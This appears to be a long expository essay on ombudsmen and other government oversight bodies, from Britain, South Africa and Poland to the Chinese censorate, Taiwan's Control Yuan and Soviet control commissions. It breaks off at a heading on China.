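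Finland copied the Swedish office in its constitution of 1919, including the power to prosecute. Denmark's first ombudsman, who took office in 1955, had no authority over judges and relied mainly on criticism and recommendations. Other countries found the Danish model easier to adopt because it left judges alone and left ministers in charge of their departments. New Zealand became the first country outside the Nordic region to appoint an ombudsman, in 1962.

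Britain followed in 1967 but let people complain only through their member of parliament, because MPs wanted to keep the job of taking up constituents' grievances. That rule still applies to complaints about government departments. Later, new democracies such as Spain and Poland also made their ombudsmen responsible for protecting human rights.

In 2019 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, counted ombudsman institutions in more than 140 states, including states that have only regional or local ones. The International Ombudsman Institute, an association of these offices, has more than 200 members in over 100 countries.

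### One complaint, from start to finish

In 2018 Damian Murray complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that a religious charity had concealed the sexual abuse of pupils by the head of its school and had publicly honoured the man when he died. The Commission gave the charity advice and closed the case in January 2019. Murray then complained about its handling of the case, and the Commission rejected that complaint. In late 2020 he turned to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, who covers government departments and the National Health Service. The High Court judgment in *Charity Commission for England and Wales v Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (Fordham, 2026) describes what happened next.

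The ombudsman first has to decide whether the office can take a case. An MP has to refer the complaint, and the complainant has to claim an injustice caused by maladministration, meaning administrative failings such as delay, bias or ignoring relevant facts. The ombudsman may not question a decision merely because someone else would have decided differently.

Investigators then collect the files. They can demand documents and testimony much as a court can, and in return they must keep the investigation private. Before concluding, they send both sides a provisional view. Karl Banister, the deputy ombudsman, told MPs in the Committee of Privileges' *Matter referred on 4 September 2025* (2025) that their replies very often change the conclusions.

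In the final report, published in March 2024, the ombudsman concluded that the Commission could not show it had weighed Murray's information when it assessed the risk, and that this had left him with no confidence in the regulator. The ombudsman recommended that someone independent review the case, and that the Commission and the Department for Education, which Murray had also complained about, pay him £2,000 between them.

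The Commission paid and apologised, but it rejected the finding about its reasoning and threatened to sue. After mediation, the ombudsman's office agreed that the reviewer could come from inside the Commission. The internal reviewer sent Murray a ten-page report but withheld the decision log and the analysis behind it. Banister decided that the injustice remained, and in March 2025 he announced that the office would lay a special report before Parliament, its last resort when an agency does not comply. The office has done this only about a dozen times in ten years, according to *Letter from Karl Banister, Deputy PHSO Ombudsman on the Special Reports* (2026), a summary on Beyond The Vote, a website that covers parliamentary papers.

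The Commission asked a court to quash that decision, and the ombudsman's office held the report back while the case was pending. In September 2025 the House of Commons ordered the office to hand over this report and one on a similar complaint by Lara Hall. Simon Hoare, the MP who proposed the order, said he did not know which side was right because MPs had not seen the reports, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th September 2025* (2025) records.

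In March 2026, Fordham refused to let the lawsuit proceed. The Commons already had the reports, so there was little left to decide, and he also thought the Commission's arguments were hopeless. The Commission had argued that it complied simply by holding a review. He answered that the review was supposed to remedy an injustice, so the ombudsman could judge whether it had.

In July the Committee of Privileges found the Commission in contempt of Parliament for trying to block the reports. Rozenberg's *Charity Commission in contempt* reports that the committee called the chief executive's denials that this was the purpose "patently untrue". The Commission apologised "unreservedly", according to Civil Society's *Commission apologises ‘unreservedly’ after being found in contempt of parliament* (2026). Three weeks later a minister expressed "full confidence" in the Commission's leadership.

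By then the Commission had agreed to appoint an independent reviewer, as originally recommended. Banister told MPs that with hindsight he would not have given way on that point (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman’s investigations into the Charity Commission*, 2026). Murray had waited more than five years since complaining to the ombudsman. The Commission lost in court and in Parliament, but its lawsuit kept the report from MPs for almost six months.

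### Why agencies usually comply

Banister told the same committee that agencies fully comply with well over 99% of the office's reports. A minister admitted in Parallel Parliament's *Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) that the government keeps no central record of the recommendations, so it cannot offer its own figure.

Few complaints lead to a recommendation. In 2024–25 the office investigated 722 cases in detail, fewer than 2% of those it decided, according to a critics' letter that Beyond The Vote (2026) summarises. It upholds about 60% of complaints at least in part, but the critics think this figure is misleading because so few complaints get a detailed investigation. The number of complaints it passes to investigators rose by 64% between 2022–23 and 2025–26. Beyond The Vote (2026) also quotes the office's forecast that delays will affect more than 5,500 cases in 2026–27,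 with waits of over a year for a caseworker.

Wales has a separate ombudsman, the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales, for local councils, health boards and housing associations. These bodies account for 85% of its new cases, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026). Complaints about health boards rose by 42% in a year, those about councils by 27% and those about housing associations by 25%. Some groups still rarely complain, and compliance rates do not measure this.

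Banister attributes the high British compliance rate to careful investigation, which is probably part of the explanation. An agency that has commented on a draft has fewer errors to complain about. But most recommendations also require little of the department. A department that refuses to apologise and pay £2,000 risks hostile questions from MPs, which would do it more harm than complying. To get agreement, the office may also ask for less than it thinks right, as it did for Murray. Such a compromise raises the compliance rate but does little for the complainant.

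British ministers also have a legal reason to take the ombudsman seriously. In *Bradley*, a 2008 case about failed company pension schemes, the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject a finding of maladministration only for cogent reasons, and that preferring the department's own view is not enough.

### The pensions of women born in the 1950s

A compliance rate gives a £2,000 payment the same weight as a multibillion-pound compensation scheme. The British office's largest defeat concerns women born in the 1950s. In 1995 Parliament decided to raise women's state pension age from 60 to 65, in stages from 2010. The Department for Work and Pensions publicised the change but did not start writing to the affected women individually until April 2009. The ombudsman concluded that it should have started sending the letters in December 2006, and that the 28-month delay was maladministration.

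The ombudsman found that the delay did not directly cost the women money, but that some lost the chance to plan differently. In the final report, in March 2024, the ombudsman proposed between £1,000 and £2,950 for each of the six women whose cases the office had examined, and a remedy for others who had suffered the same injustice. Paying every woman in the age group would have cost between £3.5 billion and £10.5 billion. Because the office expected the department to refuse, it asked Parliament to devise a scheme.

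The government refused compensation in December 2024, and the campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality took it to court. Shortly before the trial, the government withdrew its decision because officials had not shown ministers a relevant study from 2007. On 29 January 2026 it refused again, this time relying on the study.

In *Government's new decision* (2026), the UK government accepts that the department was late and apologises, but argues that most women would not have read an earlier letter. A 2007 study examined unsolicited pension forecasts that the department had posted. Only 59% of women in their fifties and 30% of people in their forties had read any of the mailing, and those who knew least about pensions were the least likely to read it. The government adds that most of the women already knew that pension ages were rising and could have checked when they would reach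 theirs.

The government is right that an unread letter changes nothing and that a flat payment would go to many women who had lost nothing, but these are reasons to narrow the scheme. The lower cost estimate implies about 3.5 million recipients. The government roughly estimates that 45% of them would have read a letter, which is more than 1.5 million women. Many of them already knew their pension age, but surely not all.

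The government's stronger objection is that nobody can now establish what each woman knew twenty years ago. The chair of the Work and Pensions Committee suggested basing payments on how far a woman's pension age had moved and how much notice she had received, but the government thought this too likely to pay the wrong people. Banister suggested letting women apply with a statement of what they had not known and how it had affected them, which the government thought impractical.

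Paula Sussex, the current ombudsman, wrote to MPs that she had no power to compel the government and that Parliament should decide whether it had done enough. Beyond The Vote's *Letter from Paula Sussex, Ombudsman and Chair, Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman* (2026) quotes her as saying such refusals can "damage public trust".

The campaigners have sued again. *The DWP is still defying the Ombudsman* (2026), by Women Against State Pension Inequality, argues that the government's reasons are not cogent. It says the government ignored the women's loss of control over their finances, which the ombudsman had identified as a separate injustice. It also says the department's own research in 2006 and 2007 found that many women did not know they were affected and that personal letters were likely to work. Even if the campaigners win, the court can only make the government decide a third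 time.

The case was still waiting for a judge's permission to proceed in August 2026. In October a minister put the department's likely legal costs at about £120,000 plus tax in a parliamentary answer (UK Parliament, *Women against State Pension Inequality*, 2026), and another answer referred back to the January refusal. Andy Burnham, now prime minister, had told activists before taking office that the women deserved "some recompense". *Burnham rows back on £10bn Waspi women offer* (Alencar, 2026) reports that he had backed away from that by 11 June.

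Governments have sometimes accepted an ombudsman's findings after first rejecting them. In 2008 the ombudsman found that regulators had failed people who had saved with the insurer Equitable Life. The government rejected several of the findings, and a year later the High Court ruled that some of those rejections lacked cogent reasons. After the 2010 election a new government accepted the findings and offered £1.5 billion, roughly a third of the estimated losses.

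### Binding remedies in South Africa

South Africa's constitution lets its ombudsman, the Public Protector, "take appropriate remedial action". For years nobody was sure whether the government had to obey.

In March 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, reported on building work at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. She estimated that the work, supposedly done for security, cost the state about 246 million rand. She concluded that Zuma should repay a reasonable share of the cost of features that had nothing to do with security, including a swimming pool, a cattle enclosure and an amphitheatre. Zuma did not pay. His police minister reported that he owed nothing, partly because firefighters could use the pool, and the National Assembly, where Zuma's party had a majority, accepted that report.

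Opposition parties took the dispute to the Constitutional Court. In March 2016 the judges held unanimously that the Public Protector's remedies are binding unless a court sets them aside, although their exact effect depends on how she words each one. Zuma could have asked a court to review Madonsela's report, but he could not follow his minister's report instead. The court found that both he and the Assembly had breached the constitution. That September he repaid 7.8 million rand, the amount the Treasury had calculated.

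Under the ruling, a South African government that objects to a remedy has to go to court, whereas in Britain the people who want the remedy have to sue. Women Against State Pension Inequality spent £364,506 on its first case against the government's refusal and recovered £180,000 of it. Nkandla also shows that a binding remedy can be effective even when the governing party controls parliament. The National Assembly had received Madonsela's report and sided with the president.

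Busisiwe Mkhwebane succeeded Madonsela in October 2016, and her tenure showed the risk in these powers. In 2017 she ordered the recovery of 1.125 billion rand from the bank Absa over an apartheid-era bailout of another bank. She also told Parliament to start changing the central bank's constitutional mandate. Courts overturned both orders. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld a ruling that she personally pay 15% of the central bank's legal costs, because she had not been honest about her investigation.

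President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended her in June 2022, a day after she announced an inquiry into a theft of foreign currency from his farm. One court thought the suspension might have been retaliation, but the Constitutional Court later upheld it. In September 2023, about a month before her seven-year term was due to end, the National Assembly voted to remove her for misconduct and incompetence. The vote was 318 to 43, well above the two-thirds majority required.

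Zuma appointed both Madonsela and Mkhwebane on the Assembly's recommendation. Absa and the central bank could have ignored Mkhwebane's remedies if they had only been advice, but because they were binding, the two had to spend months challenging them in court. Binding power therefore makes a bad appointment more harmful, but the South African courts limited the damage and also enforced Madonsela's remedy against a president. On balance, the power seems worth having in a country with courts like these. A government that controls the courts could have unwelcome remedies set aside and let a loyal ombudsman's orders stand.

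Binding power is harder to defend for a scheme as large as the British pension proposal, because an unelected official would be committing billions that Parliament had not approved. A cap on awards would avoid this problem. Britain's ombudsman for private finance companies can already make binding awards up to a fixed sum. A similar rule for public bodies would have covered Murray's £2,000, though a monetary cap is harder to apply to an independent review.

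### The Venice Principles and Adam Bodnar

In March 2019 the Venice Commission adopted 25 standards for ombudsmen, known as the Venice Principles. Like the auditors' declarations, they do not bind governments. Parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman, by more than a simple majority. The term should be longer than parliament's own and preferably last at least seven years, without re-election. Removal should require at least as large a majority as election. The ombudsman should have enough money, unrestricted access to documents, and immunity for official acts that continues after the ombudsman leaves office. The Principles do not require binding remedies, but the ombudsman should have a legally enforceable right to an answer from officials within a reasonable time.

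Poland's parliament elected Adam Bodnar commissioner for human rights in the summer of 2015, a few months before the Law and Justice party won power. He challenged the new government's changes to the courts and defended minorities it disliked. The governing majority cut his budget, its politicians called for his resignation, and in 2019 state television sued him unsuccessfully over remarks about its coverage. The government could not easily dismiss him, but his five-year term ended in September 2020.

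A successor needed the approval of both houses of parliament. Law and Justice controlled the lower house and the opposition controlled the Senate, so each side blocked the other's candidates. Bodnar stayed on under a law that kept a commissioner in office until a successor took over. Law and Justice MPs challenged that law before the Constitutional Tribunal, where their party had chosen most of the judges.

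The Tribunal struck the law down on 15 April 2021, reasoning that an ordinary statute could not extend the five-year term set in the constitution. The wording gave the judges some support, but the constitution also requires the commissioner to protect people's rights, which nobody can do while the post is vacant. The Tribunal gave parliament three months to pass a new law, and Bodnar left in July.

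The deadlock ended that month, when both houses approved Marcin Wiącek, a law professor with support on both sides. The post was empty for only about a week. The Senate's veto had prolonged the dispute, but it also stopped the government from installing its own candidate.

A parliament that follows the Venice Principles could face the same problem, because requiring a large majority lets either side block an election. The Principles have no rule for when a term ends before parliament agrees on a successor. Poland had such a rule, but only in an ordinary statute. If the constitution itself had let the commissioner stay until a successor took office, the Tribunal would have found it much harder to remove Bodnar, and the government would have had less reason to prolong the deadlock. Such a rule would also let an opposition that likes the current ombudsman keep blocking replacements, so it would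 need a time limit.

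## The Chinese censorate and Taiwan's Control Yuan

Taiwan's Control Yuan is a branch of government that investigates complaints, impeaches officials and houses the national auditor. It descends from the censorate, whose officials watched the rest of the government for China's emperors for about two thousand years. The Control Yuan lost all its members on 31 July 2026, and two months later the legislature rejected everyone the president had nominated to replace them.

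### Surveillance and remonstrance

Censors reported officials' misconduct to the emperor and criticised the emperor's own decisions, tasks that historians call surveillance and remonstrance. Charles Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966), still a standard work, links surveillance to the Legalist belief that a ruler could control officials only by watching, rewarding and punishing them. It links remonstrance to the rival Confucian belief that a loyal minister had to tell the ruler when he was wrong.

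An emperor had much more reason to protect a censor who exposed a corrupt governor than one who told him to spend less on palaces. The early dynasties gave the tasks of investigating officials and criticizing the emperor to different people.

| Dynasty | Surveillance | Remonstrance |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Han (221 BCE–220 CE) | A senior minister and his deputy in the palace | Advisers at court |
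| Tang (618–907) | A separate Censorate | Other officials, some of whom could send back draft edicts |
| Song (960–1279) | The Censorate | A remonstrance bureau, whose work increasingly overlapped with the Censorate's |
| Ming (1368–1644) | The Censorate and six smaller offices that checked the ministries | The same officials |
| Qing (1644–1912) | A Censorate that absorbed the six offices in 1723 | The same officials |

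### The Han inspectors

In 106 BCE Emperor Wu of Han divided most of his empire into 13 regions and sent an inspector to each. The Han court expressed rank as a salary in bushels of grain. An inspector ranked at 600 bushels, and the governors he examined ranked at 2,000. He toured his region and returned to the capital at the end of the year to report. He could not dismiss a governor himself, and the chief ministers' staff checked his accusations before anyone lost a post.

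His instructions limited him to six subjects:

1. Powerful families who held more land than the law allowed and bullied their neighbours.
2. Governors who ignored edicts and used their office to enrich themselves.
3. Governors who judged doubtful criminal cases carelessly or punished people on a whim.
4. Governors who appointed favourites over abler candidates.
5. Governors' sons and brothers who traded on the family's influence.
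6. Governors who took bribes from local magnates and allied with them.

Some inspectors took these limits seriously. When several hundred petitioners surrounded the carriage of Zhu Bo, an inspector in the first century BCE, he told those complaining about minor county officials to go to the governor.

Zhu Bo later explained to the emperor why giving inspectors a low rank worked. Their posts were modest but they could expect generous rewards, so they were eager to prove themselves. A good inspector could become a governor, so a governor who wanted an inspector to keep quiet had to offer him something worth more than that promotion. Junior officials also had few followers, which made them less dangerous to the throne.

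The short list of subjects limited an inspector's opportunities to take bribes, since an official who may interfere in everything can charge people for leaving them alone. It also helped officials in the capital notice when an inspector had exceeded his powers or skipped an obvious scandal. Constant travel gave him less time to become friends with any one governor. In modern economic models of collusion, the bribe needed to corrupt a supervisor also depends on the rewards he can get elsewhere.

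Promotion was a weak point in the design, since an inspector who hoped to become a governor might go easy on his future colleagues. The Han court also relied more on having inspectors travel than on rotating them between regions. According to Zhu Bo, inspectors normally spent nine years in a region before promotion, long enough to form friendships there. The Ming later cut these tours to one year, but this meant sending inspectors who knew little about the province.

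Nobody can measure how much collusion the Han design prevented, but its limits on inspectors did not hold. Another official complained that inspectors were ignoring their six assigned subjects and meddling in county business. In 8 BCE two ministers persuaded the emperor that it was improper for junior men to judge senior ones, and he turned the inspectors into regional governors with a rank of 2,000 bushels. Zhu Bo had the change reversed three years later, warning that men of ordinary ability would protect themselves once they held such high rank.

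The court changed its mind twice more and restored the inspectors in 42 CE. They now had fixed headquarters and sent a clerk to the capital instead of going themselves, and the chief ministers' staff no longer checked their accusations. In 188, with rebellions spreading, a courtier named Liu Yan argued that inspectors were too weak to restore order, and the court sent senior ministers to govern some regions with troops of their own. Liu Yan took the region that is now Sichuan and stopped obeying the capital. He left the territory to his son before the dynasty fell in 220.

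The rebellions were a real emergency, and low-ranking inspectors could not have commanded armies. But an office that already covers a whole region and can discipline its governors is the obvious one to strengthen in a crisis. The Ming repeated the pattern by giving censorial titles to officials they sent to coordinate the provinces. Those posts became the provincial governorships of the Qing.

### The Ming Censorate at work

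By the mid-fifteenth century the Ming Censorate had 110 investigating censors, whose procedures Hucker describes in detail. They held the seventh of nine ranks, the same as a county magistrate, but could write directly to the emperor without their chiefs' permission. About fifty supervising secretaries of similar rank worked in six separate offices, one for each ministry. They checked that ministries carried out orders and could return an edict to the emperor for reconsideration.

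A censor on a provincial tour checked prisons, granaries and accounts, and heard complaints. He settled small matters on the spot and referred large ones to the throne. When he came back, his superiors reviewed his conduct. A censor had to give facts and dates when he impeached an official. If a censor committed a crime, the law raised his punishment by three degrees.

Hucker compared a calm decade, 1424–1434, with the turbulent years 1620–1627. In the calm decade the emperors read the censors' reports and often acted on them. In 1428 the Xuande emperor replaced the Censorate's corrupt head, Liu Guan, with Gu Zuo, who soon had about 30 censors demoted, dismissed or exiled.

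Later emperors showed how easily they could disable the office by neglecting it. The Wanli emperor, who reigned from 1572 to 1620, left many memorials (written reports to the throne) unanswered and many posts unfilled. By one contemporary count, only five investigating censors and four supervising secretaries remained at work in the capital.

### Wei Zhongxian's purge

Wanli's grandson, the Tianqi emperor, came to the throne in 1620 at 14 and preferred carpentry to government. Wei Zhongxian, a palace eunuch and an ally of the emperor's former wet nurse, became the most powerful man at court. He held a senior post in the eunuch office that handled memorials and wrote out the emperor's replies. He also ran the Eastern Depot, a secret police force.

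In the summer of 1624, Yang Lian, a deputy head of the Censorate, accused Wei of 24 crimes, including usurping the emperor's authority. Yang had planned to present the charges to the emperor in person, but the court cancelled that day's audience. Fearing a leak, he handed his memorial in at a palace gate. According to the official Ming history, the emperor asked one of Wei's allies to read it aloud, and the man skipped the most damaging passages. The emperor reprimanded Yang. Wei then kept the emperor away from court for three days. When audiences resumed, armed eunuchs lined the steps and officials had orders not to speak.

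Dozens of officials wrote in support of Yang. Wei had one of them flogged so badly that he died, and by the end of the year Yang and his main allies had lost their posts. In 1625 Wei's agents arrested Yang and five others on an invented charge of taking bribes from a disgraced general. Five of the six had served as censors or supervising secretaries, and those five died after torture in the prison of the Embroidered Uniform Guard, the emperor's bodyguard and political police. The sixth, Gu Dazhang, had been moved to the Ministry of Justice's prison, where he hanged himself rather than go back to the Guard's. In 1626 Wei had three more censors killed. Gao Panlong, a former head of the Censorate, drowned himself before the guards could arrest him.

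Wei had also gained a useful ally through the Censorate's discipline of its own members. In 1624 Gao had reported a censor named Cui Chengxiu for corruption on a provincial tour. Cui went to Wei for protection, helped him choose whom to purge, and later headed the Censorate.

Tianqi died in 1627, and officials soon submitted new accusations against Wei to the next emperor, Chongzhen. The law had not changed since 1624, but Chongzhen acted on the accusations and banished Wei, who hanged himself that December.

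Yang had done his job about as well as anyone could, but he could send his accusations only to the emperor, whose correspondence passed through the accused man's office. He could not send a copy to a legislature, and no court could hear the case against the emperor's wishes. In 1626, people in Suzhou rioted when guards came to arrest a popular former official, and Wei's government executed five of the rioters.

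### A duty to criticise and a freedom to punish

The duty to remonstrate gave critics some protection. An emperor who killed an honest official could expect historians to call him a tyrant and later rulers to honour the victim, as Chongzhen honoured Yang. In 1519 the Zhengde emperor wanted to tour the south, and officials protested that the trip was costly and dangerous. He had more than 140 of them flogged, and about a dozen died, but he put off the trip for several months.

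Emperors punished criticism for how much it hurt them, which had little to do with whether it was true. The threat of punishment would therefore silence a cautious official with good evidence, but not a zealot or someone with a powerful faction behind him. It might still have improved the criticism emperors received by discouraging trivial complaints. Emperors often said that their critics were only trying to make a name for themselves, and some probably were.

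Remonstrance worked well under emperors who wanted it, though they were probably the ones who needed it least. Even a tolerant emperor could not guarantee that he would stay tolerant. Taizong of Tang (reigned 626–649) became famous for accepting blunt advice from his minister Wei Zheng, but after Wei died, Taizong came to suspect him of disloyalty and had his memorial stone knocked down. He had it put back up after a failed war in Korea that he thought Wei would have talked him out of.

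### Sun Yat-sen's fifth power

Sun Yat-sen, whose movement helped overthrow the Qing in 1911–12, wanted to keep the censorate without the emperor. In a speech in Tokyo in 1906, he proposed adding two Chinese powers to the Western legislature, executive and judiciary. One would examine candidates for public office, and the other, the control power, would investigate and impeach officials. Western parliaments held the power to investigate and impeach, and Sun thought they used it to bully the executive. He wanted the control power to be independent of both the legislature and the executive.

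The Control Yuan first took shape in 1928, and the constitution of 1947, which the government brought to Taiwan when it lost the Chinese civil war, made it one of five branches. It can act against officials and ministries in several ways:

- Impeachment. Two members propose it and at least nine others review it. If they agree, the case goes to a disciplinary court, which decides on the penalty.
- Censure. In urgent cases, one member, with the agreement of at least three others, can ask an official's superior to suspend the official.
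- Corrective measures. Members can tell a ministry to put something right, and it has two months to reply.
- Audit. The National Audit Office belongs to the Control Yuan, although the president nominates the auditor general separately and the legislature confirms the choice.

The Control Yuan also enforces laws on political donations, conflicts of interest and politicians' asset declarations. These laws apply to legislators too.

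Under the 1947 constitution, provincial and city councils elected the Control Yuan's members. Amendments in 1992 ended these elections and had the president nominate 29 members for six-year terms. The National Assembly, a separate elected body, confirmed the nominees at first, and the legislature took over in 2000. The legislature could then leave the office without members by refusing to confirm nominees, although Sun had wanted to keep the control power separate from the legislature.

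### Empty seats from 2005 to 2008

That arrangement broke down the first time members' terms ended while rival camps held the presidency and the legislature. President Chen Shui-bian of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) nominated new members in December 2004. The opposition majority in the legislature, led by the Kuomintang (KMT), the party Sun had founded, refused to put the nominations on the agenda. The old members left at the end of January 2005, and the seats stayed empty for three and a half years.

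In August 2007 the constitutional court ruled that the legislature had breached the constitution by refusing to consider nominees at all. But the court could not choose members itself, and the KMT still did not act. New members took office in August 2008, after the KMT had won the presidency.

The office's staff went on accepting complaints and collecting documents during the gap, including material on Chiang Kuo-ching, a soldier whom the state had executed in 1997 for murdering a young girl. The new members took up his case quickly, according to *監院「停擺模式」啟動！沒監委彈劾、 政治獻金裁罰全卡住* (王, 2026), and a military court cleared him posthumously in 2011. The preparation was useful, but a person with an urgent complaint in 2005 had to wait until 2008 for anyone with the power to investigate it.

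Legislators have also rejected individual nominees. In 2014 they turned down 11, and those seats stayed empty until 2018 (郭, 2026, *監院存廢風暴！ 陳水扁任內停擺3年半、馬英九執政監委缺11人*). With its remaining 18 members, the Control Yuan could still impeach officials.

### Budget cuts and the vote of September 2026

The KMT and the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP) have held a majority in the legislature since 2024, while the DPP's Lai Ching-te is president. In January 2025 the two parties cut the Control Yuan's operating budget from NT$240 million to NT$10 million, or about US$330,000. Most of its total budget of NT$1.09 billion pays salaries, so the staff kept their jobs but had almost no money to work with. The office halted many investigations and missed two months of electricity payments, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. In May 2025 the Constitutional Court agreed to hear the Control Yuan's challenge to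 the cuts. In July 2026 the KMT proposed cutting another NT$300 million, according to Hioe (2026) in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*.

The members' terms ended that month. Lai had named 29 successors in June, but two, both with ties to the KMT, declined. On 29 September the legislature rejected the other 27 (Focus Taiwan, *KMT, TPP legislators reject all 27 of Lai's Control Yuan nominees*, 2026).

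Without members, the Control Yuan cannot impeach anyone, order corrective measures or fine politicians over donations. It also cannot decide whether to appeal the disciplinary court's rulings on earlier impeachments within the 20-day limit. The National Human Rights Commission, whose members come from the Control Yuan, has also stopped work.

The staff's remaining powers have also caused a dispute. In early September the KMT and TPP accused the office of withholding a notice about a DPP minister it had fined, while pursuing the TPP's former chairman, Ko Wen-je, over political donations. The Control Yuan answered that publishing such a notice required a decision by members but investigating Ko did not, according to *KMT and TPP caucuses slam the Control Yuan* (Lin, Chen and Chin, 2026). The distinction may be legally correct, but it predictably raised suspicion because an office without members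 was still investigating an opposition leader.

Staff also wrote to Taipei's education department about a publicly funded trip to the United States by the son of the city's KMT mayor. Opposition politicians compared the office to the Embroidered Uniform Guard, according to 曾 (2026), in *藍白又要全面封殺!監委同意權29日投票 監院面臨空轉危機*. The comparison is odd because the office descends from the censorate, and the Guard tortured the censor Yang Lian.

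### Whether to abolish the Control Yuan

The DPP long wanted to remove the Control Yuan from the constitution, and in June 2026 parties across the spectrum signalled support for abolishing it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cross-party support to abolish Control Yuan grows as nominee withdraws* (2026).

Critics say that the Control Yuan punishes minor officials and spares powerful ones, and that presidents use its seats to reward allies. When the KMT and TPP asked it to impeach the premier in late 2025, it declined to take the case. A KMT legislator argued that the members who left in 2026 had achieved less with nearly every seat filled than earlier groups had with many seats vacant. That comparison means little without an agreed measure of achievement, but the complaint about patronage is harder to dismiss when one party's president nominates all the members to the same six-year term.

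Other democracies also manage without such a branch. 吳 (2026) reports in *立院明表決監察委員人事案 陳永興籲勿讓憲政機關空轉* that the legislature's research office pointed to Sweden, where parliament elects four ombudsmen and has its own national audit office. If Taiwan split the work this way, one failed vote could not stop work on complaints, discipline and human rights all at once.

The office's defenders point to the cases it has taken up. The Judicial Reform Foundation, a Taiwanese legal charity that has often criticised the Control Yuan, lists cases involving wrongful convictions, workplace bullying and the treatment of migrant workers. According to *國民黨、民眾黨全面封殺監察院人事案！司改會：誰來回應人民冤屈* (張, 2026), the foundation said that people with such complaints now have no idea when anyone will investigate them. The foundation had asked the legislature to judge each nominee separately, not to approve them all.

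The KMT replied that leaving the posts empty was better than filling them badly. It called the list a set of rewards for DPP politicians and asked Lai for experts without party ties, according to 黃 (2026), in *監院人事全封殺 藍黨團給理由：吃相實在太難看*. A former Control Yuan member objected more specifically at an August hearing that 15 of the 27 nominees were 65 or older, almost half came from law or social welfare, and none was an engineer. These are fair reasons to reject some of the nominees, but they don't show that all 27 were unfit, and legislators had announced their opposition before questioning anyone.

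Legislators also have an interest in the outcome, because the Control Yuan polices their donations and asset declarations. It was pursuing the TPP's founder when the party voted on it. The DPP defended the office, whose members DPP presidents had chosen.

*藍喊話先凍結監院人事再廢除 綠：修憲前就杯葛有違憲疑慮* (方, 2026) reports that some KMT legislators want to freeze the Control Yuan first and abolish it later. The case for replacing the Control Yuan is good, but freezing it does not bring a replacement closer. Three-quarters of the legislators present must vote for a constitutional amendment, and the KMT and TPP cannot reach that share without the DPP. More than half of all eligible voters must then approve it. In 2022 a proposal to lower the voting age to 18, which every major party supported, won about 5.6 million of the 9.6 million votes it needed.

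The KMT's chairwoman has said that the threshold is too high and that amending the constitution is not a priority for now (吳, 2026, *監察院8/1起面臨空窗期 新監委上任還須通過哪些程序？*). A more workable bargain would combine a smaller, less partisan list of nominees with, if the constitution allows, a bill to stagger their terms so that the seats never all fall vacant at once.

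## Control commissions in communist party-states

Control commissions are party bodies that investigate the members of a ruling communist party, who hold nearly all the senior posts in government. A commission may be able to detain a minister or end a governor's career, but it takes orders from the party leadership and cannot investigate a top leader without the leadership's consent. Censors in imperial China, by contrast, were supposed to criticise the emperor as well as his officials.

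### Lenin and the Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate

The Soviet government created the Workers' and Peasants' Inspectorate, usually called Rabkrin, in February 1920 to audit ministries and state enterprises. Joseph Stalin was its first head. Workers and peasants were supposed to help check on officials, many of whom had served the tsar. The Communist Party set up a separate Control Commission the same year to deal with misconduct by party members. The *Draft Decision for the Politbureau of the CC, RCP(b) (October 26, 1920)* asked Felix Dzerzhinsky, who also ran the secret police, to give the commission at least three hours a day, so that it would become an "organ of Party and proletarian conscience".

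By early 1923 Lenin was seriously ill and thought Rabkrin had failed. In *Better Fewer, But Better* (1923), his last article, he wrote that it did not enjoy "the slightest authority" and that no other institution was worse organised. He had proposed a remedy that January, in *How We Should Reorganise the Workers' and Peasants' Inspection* (1923):

- Rabkrin would shrink to 300 or 400 well-paid employees, chosen for conscientiousness and tested on their knowledge of the state machinery and of management.
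- It would merge with the party's Central Control Commission. The commission would gain 75 to 100 new members, all workers and peasants, with the same rights as members of the Central Committee, which governed the party between congresses.
- A fixed number of these members would attend every meeting of the Politburo, the small group that ran the party from day to day. They would normally see all its papers at least a day ahead.

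Lenin wanted nobody's authority, not even that of the General Secretary (then Stalin), to stop the commission's members from "putting questions, verifying documents".

Lenin expected people to object to merging a party body with a state one. He answered that party and state bodies already worked well together in foreign policy, and that an inspectorate covering the whole state needed the same arrangement. He had a point, because a ministry could ignore an inspectorate with no standing but not one whose members attended Politburo meetings. The plan's weakness was that the party congress would elect those members, and Stalin's secretariat was gaining control over who became a delegate.

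### The Soviet commissions after Lenin

Leon Trotsky, who as Stalin's main rival was hardly neutral, later wrote that Stalin and his allies at first opposed even printing Lenin's January article, and then worked to make the plan harmless. Later events fit his account. In April 1923 the congress approved the merger, and Valerian Kuibyshev, an ally of Stalin, took charge of both bodies. The enlarged commission held joint meetings with the Central Committee, where its members gave Stalin extra votes. In October 1923 one such meeting condemned Trotsky's criticisms of the leadership. In October 1927 another removed him and Grigory Zinoviev from the Central Committee, and by mid-November both had been expelled from the party.

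Rabkrin kept inspecting ministries and factories throughout these years, but the commission increasingly punished dissent. In 1932 Martemyan Ryutin, a party official, was the main author of a 200-page platform against Stalin. The secret police arrested him that September. The commission then expelled his associates from the party, along with Zinoviev and others who had known about the document and not reported it. The state executed Ryutin in 1937.

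The party congress of 1934 abolished both bodies. A Commission of Soviet Control took over state inspection, according to *Rabkrin Established* (1923), an English edition of Rabkrin's statute. A new party control commission worked under the Central Committee, not beside it, so nothing remained of the right to question the leadership, which Lenin had wanted.

Nikita Khrushchev combined party and state control again in November 1962 and put Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, in charge of the new Party-State Control Committee. Shelepin was also a party secretary and a deputy prime minister, and his committee had branches across the country that could investigate both ministries and local party organisations. East Germany copied the design within months. Shelepin helped to remove Khrushchev in October 1964. Leonid Brezhnev, the new leader, had good reason to fear that Shelepin might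 help to remove him too, and he dissolved the committee in December 1965. The People's Control committees that replaced it could inspect factories and ministries but had no authority over the party.

Soviet leaders never found a stable arrangement for their inspectorates. Ministries could ignore an inspectorate that lacked the party's authority, but giving it that authority could make its head a rival to the leader.

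### How China's two commissions fit together

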